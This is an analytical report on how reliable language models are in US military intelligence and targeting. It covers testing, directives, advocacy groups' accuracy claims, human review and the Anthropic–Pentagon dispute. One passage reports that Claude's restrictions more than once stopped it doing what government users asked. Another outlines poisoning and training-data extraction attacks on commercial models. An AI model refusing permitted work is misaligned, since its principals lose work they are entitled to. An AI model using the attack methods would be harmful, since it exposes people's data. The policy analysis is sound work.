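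Trying out a model before judging it is reasonable while the work is experimental. Shanahan was happy for officials to "play around with it", but said that operational use required the companies' test results and the government's own ability to test. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, went further, arguing that military and safety-critical systems have always needed independent assessment and that the four models would probably fall short of the usual standards.

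The experimental phase was short. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The department may have tested the models thoroughly by then, but it hasn't published any results.

Some of the testing depends on companies with a stake in the outcome. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which also sells it language models, to develop a framework for evaluating such models. Industry leaders have proposed that "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the self-regulation that US aviation authorities allowed Boeing before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Using companies' help makes sense because they know their own models best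 and the government is short of specialists, but this does not justify letting them decide whether their own products pass.

Secrecy makes outside testing even harder. University researchers can't see the intercepts, and an agency can't publish a model's mistakes without revealing whom it was listening to. The company that made the model may never learn how it failed on a classified network. The agency may not know what the model was trained on, and may not have its weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Shanahan said access to the weights would let the government do far more testing, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop it does not share them.

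An agency could reduce the problem by giving security clearances to testers who don't answer to the office that bought the model. Toh and Ayoub suggest publishing unclassified summaries of how agencies use AI and whether they have tested it adequately. Researchers can also write imitation intercepts, though these will contain only the difficulties the researchers thought to include.

### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

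The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. It oversees 268 weapons systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the office's staff and ended all its contractor support. In his May 2025 order, Hegseth described the functions he was cutting as redundant and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

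The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders avoid harming civilians, shrank even more. Its staff fell from roughly 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to the Pentagon's annual report, which Shoker and Dorsey cite. The centre developed the layer of civilian data for Maven.

These figures measure the loss of capacity, not how many errors it caused. A chatbot that summarises files may not count as a major weapons system, so the cuts to the testing office probably matter more for AI inside drones and battle networks. The loss at the civilian centre affects language models in targeting more directly, because the centre's staff knew what a summary must include.

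Hegseth argues for speed, saying that the Pentagon buys new technology at an "unacceptably slow" pace and should be "on a wartime footing". Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software, blames regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China. Vincent reports that defence officials also say AI has to help American commanders decide faster than their opponents. Delay does have drawbacks, because intercepts may go unread while testers examine a summarising tool.

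The argument is much stronger for office work and experiments than for targeting. Skipping tests can also waste years. In 2021 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would find them comfortable. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. As of March 2026, the Army had still not chosen an effective prototype.

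### The Pentagon's principles and directives

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To make AI equitable, the department takes steps to minimise unintended bias. A system is traceable if the people who use it understand how it was built and can audit its methods and data. It is reliable if it has well-defined uses and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life. It is governable if operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

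The second of those definitions does not fit a chatbot that two million people use for any purpose well, because nobody can test it for every use. An agency could instead approve a model for particular tasks, such as summarising contracts, and forbid others until it has tested them.

Toh and Ayoub point out that the principles are not legally binding, although the Pentagon can write them into directives and contracts. They have also been hard to enforce. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, turned them into worksheets for its suppliers. Its own review a year later found that companies tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

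Directive 3000.09 is binding, but it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not software that only gives advice. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that a system was robust enough to minimise failures, but the 2023 version loosened this to "sufficient confidence", which it does not define. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee the absence of failures, but without a numerical threshold it gives testers little to enforce. Since 2025 Congress has required the Pentagon to report any waivers of the directive.

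### The revoked 2024 memorandum

National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden's administration issued in October 2024, came closest to a general rule for AI that advises people. It applied to national security systems other than autonomous weapons, and it seems to have covered software that identifies targets. Agencies had to list their "high-impact" uses, such as classifying a person as a terrorist, and for each one assess the likely effects, test the system, reduce bias and train its operators.

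An agency's chief AI officer could waive the memorandum's requirements if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers lasted a year, but the officer could renew them indefinitely. Agencies didn't have to give Congress their lists of high-impact uses. They also didn't have to support their assessments with specific metrics, although the equivalent rules for civilian agencies required this. The Pentagon could therefore have followed the memorandum without publishing any error rates.

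Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026 that the Trump administration was still considering how to update the memorandum. The administration had revoked it by September, according to the senators' letter about the ship case.

Intelligence analysts are left mainly with Directives 203 and 206 and the standard on citing AI, none of which sets a minimum accuracy for a model used for a report. The federal rules on ideological neutrality deal mostly with political slant.

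### Britain and NATO

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles that closely resemble the American ones: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO has no inspectorate to enforce them, so their effect depends on what each country does.

Britain has gone somewhat further. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that requires the ministry's organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems and name senior officers responsible for them. The directive is an internal rule, not a law, and the ministry hasn't published error rates for language models either. Naming a responsible officer is still useful, because investigators then know whom to ask about the tests.

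### The missing standard for verification

Lillis and Cohen reported in September that there was no common standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon and ODNI do not appear to have announced one since.

In December 2025, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to write a common framework for doing so by June 2027. The framework could stop offices from using different tests, but it would not by itself specify what an analyst should check before sending out a report.

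In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. As Vincent describes it, the companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that the problem was material. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

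The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act is mainly about security, so a chatbot that occasionally mistakes one kind of cargo for another might not count as a vulnerability or as worrying behaviour under the bill. On a classified network, the company might not know about the mistakes.

In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved an intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 that prioritised AI and oversight, according to Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged lawmakers to add firm safeguards to that year's defence bill.

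The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes the year's intelligence authorisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December, and the bill is not yet law. Its title on research and testing has sections on the operational testing office's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test hubs, and a pilot programme for the data security of AI systems. No heading in that title mentions language models or the checking of AI-written intelligence.

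## What advocacy groups argue, and the replies

Public argument over language models in war goes back at least to January 2024, when OpenAI changed its usage policy. Until 10 January the policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that the new version prohibited harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer included the words "military and warfare".

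Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that because of language models' well-known bias and hallucination, using them in war "can only lead to imprecise and biased operations" that would probably kill more civilians. Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, was at the time an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits. She had also co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use.

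OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, replied that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember, and that the rule against harming others applied to armed forces too. It also wanted to take on some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said it would be disingenuous for a company to help build warfighting platforms while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

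"Can only" was too strong. The Intercept noted that nothing OpenAI sold at the time could plausibly kill someone directly, and most military use of chatbots is still paperwork. But Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, had raised a similar concern two months earlier, when she said that most commercial AI wasn't yet "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". And by 2026 a language model was in use inside Maven during the war with Iran.

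### Separating military systems from commercial models

AI Now set out a fuller case in October 2024. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that governments worried too much about chatbots helping someone to build a biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about the intelligence and targeting work that armed forces were already giving them. (Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app.)

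The advocacy groups' argument is mostly about security. Commercial models learn from huge amounts of web text, which includes personal information about ordinary people. Attackers can recover some of that text by studying a model's answers, without access to its weights. A hostile state could therefore use an American company's model to learn about Americans. Attackers can also plant material on web pages that developers are likely to collect, or corrupt the people who rate a model's answers. The military normally requires traceability, a record of everything that went into a system. No one can supply that record for a model trained on much of the web, so a buyer cannot rule out tampering.

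Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. They concede that a model built only for the military would still be inaccurate. Separation would help against falsehoods planted by an enemy, but not against those the model makes up, such as a colonel who doesn't exist. It might make fabrication worse, because the model would be trained on much less text, containing fewer facts. Khlaaf and colleagues don't claim to know whether military-only models are feasible and more accurate, and they ask policymakers to find out.

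When the paper came out, Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* reported that the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had also called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases". The same article describes Israel's Lavender as a foundation model, the broad type that includes language models. *Mind the Gap* correctly says that it isn't one. Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate, which critics often quote in arguments about chatbots, is therefore not evidence about them.

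The Pentagon has since gone the other way, with commercial models on GenAI.mil and on classified networks.

### Testing, exclusion or a halt

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, accepts that the military will use AI and wants it tested. Toh and Ayoub recommend expanding the Pentagon's operational testing office and negotiating contracts that give the government enough data to audit what it buys. They want Congress to write safeguards into law, starting from a bill by Senator Peter Welch that would require annual risk assessments. They also propose a commission to study whether military-only models would be safer, a question *Mind the Gap* leaves open. The center's companion piece, *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), adds that testing should continue after a system enters service.

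Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has focused on Grok. With more than 30 other organisations, it sent two letters urging federal officials and members of Congress to stop the government's use of the chatbot. When Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would adopt it, the group responded with *Grok's Record of Sexual Exploitation and Ongoing International Investigations Should Disqualify It*. The group's main evidence was that Grok had recently produced sexualised images of women and children without consent and had a record of amplifying extremist content. The Pentagon adopted Grok despite these objections. Grok's record is a good reason to doubt how carefully the company tests its products, but it is weak evidence of how often Grok would invent a detail in a summary of intercepted calls.

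Several groups want governments to stop using AI in targeting until rules exist. Human Rights Watch asks for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states can guarantee, among other things, reliable systems, lawfully gathered data and a pace that human operators can keep up with. The Dutch peace organisation PAX worked with the British charity Privacy International on *When algorithms go to war*, which calls for a similar moratorium and for immediate negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* says companies should stop supplying AI for the use of force in the meantime. The charity's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), delivered to diplomats in June, says human rights law already binds states in war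 as well as peace.

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), dated 16 June, goes furthest. Access Now, a digital rights group, holds the list of signatories. The statement calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain, and on states to stop using AI tools, including language models, in targeting. It also calls on states to stop selling language models for non-lethal military decision-making until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. Read literally, this last demand could cover a chatbot that helps officers plan a hospital's supplies. Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their policies, and only OpenAI had replied by the time of publication.

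None of these texts settles what counts as using AI in targeting. In the Israeli case in which a machine translation of a call confused "payment" with part of a grenade launcher, the software only translated and did not choose a target. A moratorium that exempted translation would therefore not have covered one of the best-documented errors in this field. But including translation would stop intelligence agencies from using the tool where they have the most unread material, which linguists could not get through on their own.

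The prospects for a treaty are poor. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States did not attend the first UN meeting on military AI more broadly, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June this year. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) expects that even a single permanent forum for such talks will be hard to achieve, because the great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

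### The argument the groups share

The groups disagree about remedies, but much of what they say about reliability fits one argument:

1. Language models make too many mistakes.
2. They make more of them in war than in tests.
3. Human reviewers don't reliably correct the mistakes.
4. Faster targeting multiplies the harm.

Advocacy groups argue that armed forces should not use language models to choose targets, at least for now. The standard replies are that models have improved, that human analysts also make mistakes, that people always make the final decision, and that rivals will adopt the technology anyway.

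### Khlaaf's accuracy figures

Advocacy groups often give a number for the first premise. In a statement for AI Now about the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, Khlaaf wrote that generative models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". In Democracy Now!'s 2026 interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she put the models' "baseline accuracy and reliability" at 30 to 60 per cent and said that using them at speed was not really different from indiscriminate targeting. Neither the statement nor the interview names a task, a model or a test.

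The second range matches Bloomberg's 2024 figures for Maven. According to Toh and Ayoub, these were the rates at which the software identified a tank in snow (30 per cent) and in near-perfect conditions (60 per cent). Khlaaf doesn't cite these results, so the match may be a coincidence. If Bloomberg's figures are the source, the range describes image recognition software from two years ago and can't be applied to a chatbot that summarises documents.

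Some results for language models also fall in Khlaaf's range. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the hard recall questions in *AA-Omniscience* correctly in 2025, and ChatGPT matched historians' coding of war aims 60 per cent of the time. But Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79 per cent of the recall questions correctly, and even in 2025 the better models made errors in only 6 or 7 per cent of their summaries on FaithJudge. Khlaaf's figures fairly described some difficult tasks a year or two ago, but they are wrong as a general rate for the models of late 2026. The rate for classified work remains unpublished.

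As with the coding of war aims, an accuracy figure has to be compared with chance. Being right half the time is no better than chance on an evenly split yes-or-no question, but far better than chance on "Who commands this brigade?" Suppose one building in 200 in a city is a military objective. Bombs dropped on buildings at random would hit a military objective 0.5 per cent of the time. A target list that was right half the time would be 100 times better, but half the strikes would still hit civilian buildings.

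The comparison with indiscriminate targeting is therefore statistically wrong. Khlaaf's legal case is stronger, because an attack can be indiscriminate in law if the attacker uses a means whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can limit effects they cannot anticipate, and that this applies whether or not civilians die in a particular attack. An officer who knew that half of a target list was wrong and struck from it without checking would have no credible defence.

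Khlaaf's account of the Israeli translation error also differs from its source. In the interview, Khlaaf said that a language model mistook "payment" for "payload" and "added people to a targeting list". The Associated Press reported that "payment" was confused with the grip of a rocket launcher, didn't identify the software, and said only that the mistake could have put people on a list. Khlaaf did say that someone caught the error. These differences don't affect the main point.

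The reply that people also make mistakes is correct but incomplete. By Bloomberg's figures, soldiers misidentified about one tank in six, and human informants and analysts were responsible for the Curveball reports and the *Yinhe* affair. Critics need a comparison of models and people working on the same files, but they mostly don't have one, and neither do supporters of the technology. A model's mistakes can also spread in a way that one analyst's do not, since thousands of people may ask the same model similar questions and get the same wrong answer.

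### Whether war makes the errors worse

Khlaaf argues that models are unlikely to solve tasks outside the data they were trained on, and that the uncertainty of war keeps producing such tasks. One example from image software is the Air Force's target-recognition system, which detected missile threats only a quarter of the time when the camera angle changed. Language models have similar difficulty with rare facts, spoken dialects and false stories that an enemy plants.

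The strong form of the claim is mistaken. In summer 2026, the best AI forecasters roughly tied with professionals on questions about events that had not happened when developers trained the models, so the answers can't have been in the training data. The weaker claim that models often perform worse on unfamiliar material is correct, and nobody can say how much worse without testing them on it.

Developers reply that they can adapt a model to military work. *Mind the Gap* acknowledges that AI companies are already training commercial models further on military data. Defense Llama was one such model, and its maker's advertising showed it giving bad advice about bombs. Further training may work better with newer models.

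### The promise that people decide

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, gave the usual official answer during the war with Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Khlaaf responded in the Democracy Now! interview that people under pressure tend to approve what the software recommends, so the difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is superficial in practice.

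How much difference human review makes depends on how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a model picks a wrong target in 5 per cent of cases. An autonomous weapon would strike all of those targets. If reviewers miss every error, adding them changes nothing, and Khlaaf is right that the distinction is superficial. If they miss 8 per cent of errors, about the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice in one experiment, only 0.4 per cent of cases end in a mistaken strike. If they miss 80 per cent, as members of the public did with a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, 4 per cent do. Both figures come from tasks unlike targeting, and they are too far apart to settle the question.

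Cooper's assurance is therefore true but doesn't answer the objection. Amnesty International's joint statement goes too far, however, in claiming that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the lethal consequences. A late check did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship, and reviewers with time, expertise and the original evidence should catch many errors. Human Rights Watch more usefully argues that an operator often cannot see that an inference is unreliable, because nothing on the screen shows it, and may then apply the law to a false picture of the situation.

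### Speed and rivals

The fourth premise is partly arithmetic:

mistaken strikes = strikes × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a headquarters strikes 10 targets a day, 10 per cent of its target files contain errors, and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors. It makes one mistaken strike every five days. It then adopts software that cuts the error rate to 4 per cent but raises the pace to 100 strikes a day, and its hurried reviewers now miss half the errors. Although the software is more accurate, the headquarters now makes two mistaken strikes a day, ten times as many as before.

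By the same calculation, the new software would cut mistaken strikes by more than half if the headquarters kept to 10 strikes a day and let its reviewers work as carefully as before. The groups' argument leaves this out. The extra deaths in the example come from the commander's choice of pace. Human Rights Watch draws on this to argue that an armed force that shortens its own time for checking targets shouldn't be able to plead lack of time as a legal defense afterwards.

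Officials reply that speed is the purpose. Cooper said AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Hegseth has promised to "win this race" by using AI from back offices to the front line. If China or Russia gives its commanders faster intelligence, they would not slow down if the United States halted its own use of AI.

That is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, and to a moratorium that nobody can verify, since an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a headquarters consulted a chatbot. It is a weak objection to testing, because a false report about a ship's cargo gave the United States no advantage over China and nearly caused a confrontation. *Mind the Gap* argues that hasty adoption of commercial models instead helps rivals by giving them new ways to attack American systems.

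### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One company that sells these models agrees with part of the critics' case. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February 2026, its chief executive explained why it would not accept the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" (Amodei, 2026). He named two exceptions, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He objected to the weapons because today's best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them.

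The statement warns against only some military uses of AI. Amodei supported Claude's use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be needed. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The statement gives no error rate and no threshold at which the company would change its mind.

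The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted Anthropic's permission for "all lawful purposes" and gave the company until the following afternoon to agree, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, a liar with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the US military, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

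If both sides meant what they said, they hardly disagreed about what the military should do with Claude that spring, but they did disagree about who should decide. Parnell's assurance was not binding, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows fully autonomous ones if senior officials approve them. But a commander also has reason to dislike a supplier having a veto. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, gave the government's view in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

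On 3 March Hegseth declared that buying AI from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, and the department cancelled its contracts. The company sued, and the courts have so far split:

- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) records. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply in wartime, in a passage that Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes.
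- In a parallel case in California, a district judge ruled in late August that the government's measures were "illegal and baseless", as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, the judge found unlawful retaliation and no meaningful threat to national security.
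- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The Pentagon also considers a model unreliable if it might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), on the September ruling, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The court's opinion also mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation then under way. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, makes much the same complaint about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

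At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The concern about unpredictability applies equally to the models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that took over Anthropic's work.

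On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. None of the judges has had to rule on whether Claude is accurate enough for any military task.

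Khlaaf, one of the critics of Anthropic's stand, called it "safety theater" and argued that models too unreliable for autonomous weapons are also too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias leads human reviewers to defer to them. This argument depends on the claim that reviewers miss nearly all of a model's errors. If they catch most of them, a model can be safe enough to advise but not to act alone, just as a trainee can draft a report that a senior officer has to sign. But Amodei relies on human review without offering any evidence that it works, and two days after his statement the United States attacked Iran, reportedly with Claude's help.

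### Critics who would object to an accurate system

Khlaaf calls inaccuracy the "real target of our scrutiny" and says that arguments about human oversight or a company's red lines distract from it. Others give inaccuracy less weight. In the joint statement published by Amnesty, the signatories say their concerns are "not limited to the errors" and include the way AI changes military operations. The critics differ fairly clearly on whether a highly accurate model would satisfy them. The answers below are inferences from what each has published.

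| Critic | Would proven accuracy meet the objection? |
|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Mostly, though the security and privacy problems in *Mind the Gap* would remain |
| Toh and Ayoub | In large part, if the tests were independent and the law protected privacy |
| Human Rights Watch | Partly; it also requires lawful data, explanations and a pace people can follow |
| Amnesty International | Probably not, while accountability and human control are missing |

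*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor's post on the ICRC's blog, objects to autonomous weapons because nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it" at the moment a life ends. An officer may have approved the weapon's deployment, but that is a different decision from choosing to kill a particular person. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) made a similar argument to the UN under the heading "Emotions versus hallucinations", saying that software lacks the human qualities that a decision to kill requires.

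Better models don't weaken this argument, and no experiment could refute it. It applies most clearly to weapons that act alone, and less clearly to a program that translates a phone call for an officer who makes the decision. People with a conscience have also killed many civilians. Toh and Ayoub raise a related concern, which researchers could study, that reducing people to entries on a ranked list may make killing too easy, even when the entries are correct. Pentagon records show that drone operators called people fleeing a strike "squirters", and President Obama later said that the machinery of targeted killing had started "becoming too easy".

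An accurate system can also serve an unlawful end. A model could identify, without error, every journalist in a city or every person who had criticised an occupying army, and so help a government to jail them. Greater accuracy would make such a system more harmful. Unit 8200's tools for spotting angry Palestinians come close to this example.

Amodei opposed autonomous weapons, one of Anthropic's two exceptions, because the models do not work well enough. He opposed the other, mass domestic surveillance, partly because they now work well enough to assemble purchased records of people's movements, browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life. He noted that the government may legally buy such records without a warrant. The Pentagon replied that it would use Claude only for lawful purposes, but that does not address an objection to what the law allows. Changing the law is up to Congress,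 and the government, Anthropic and the Brennan Center could probably agree on that.
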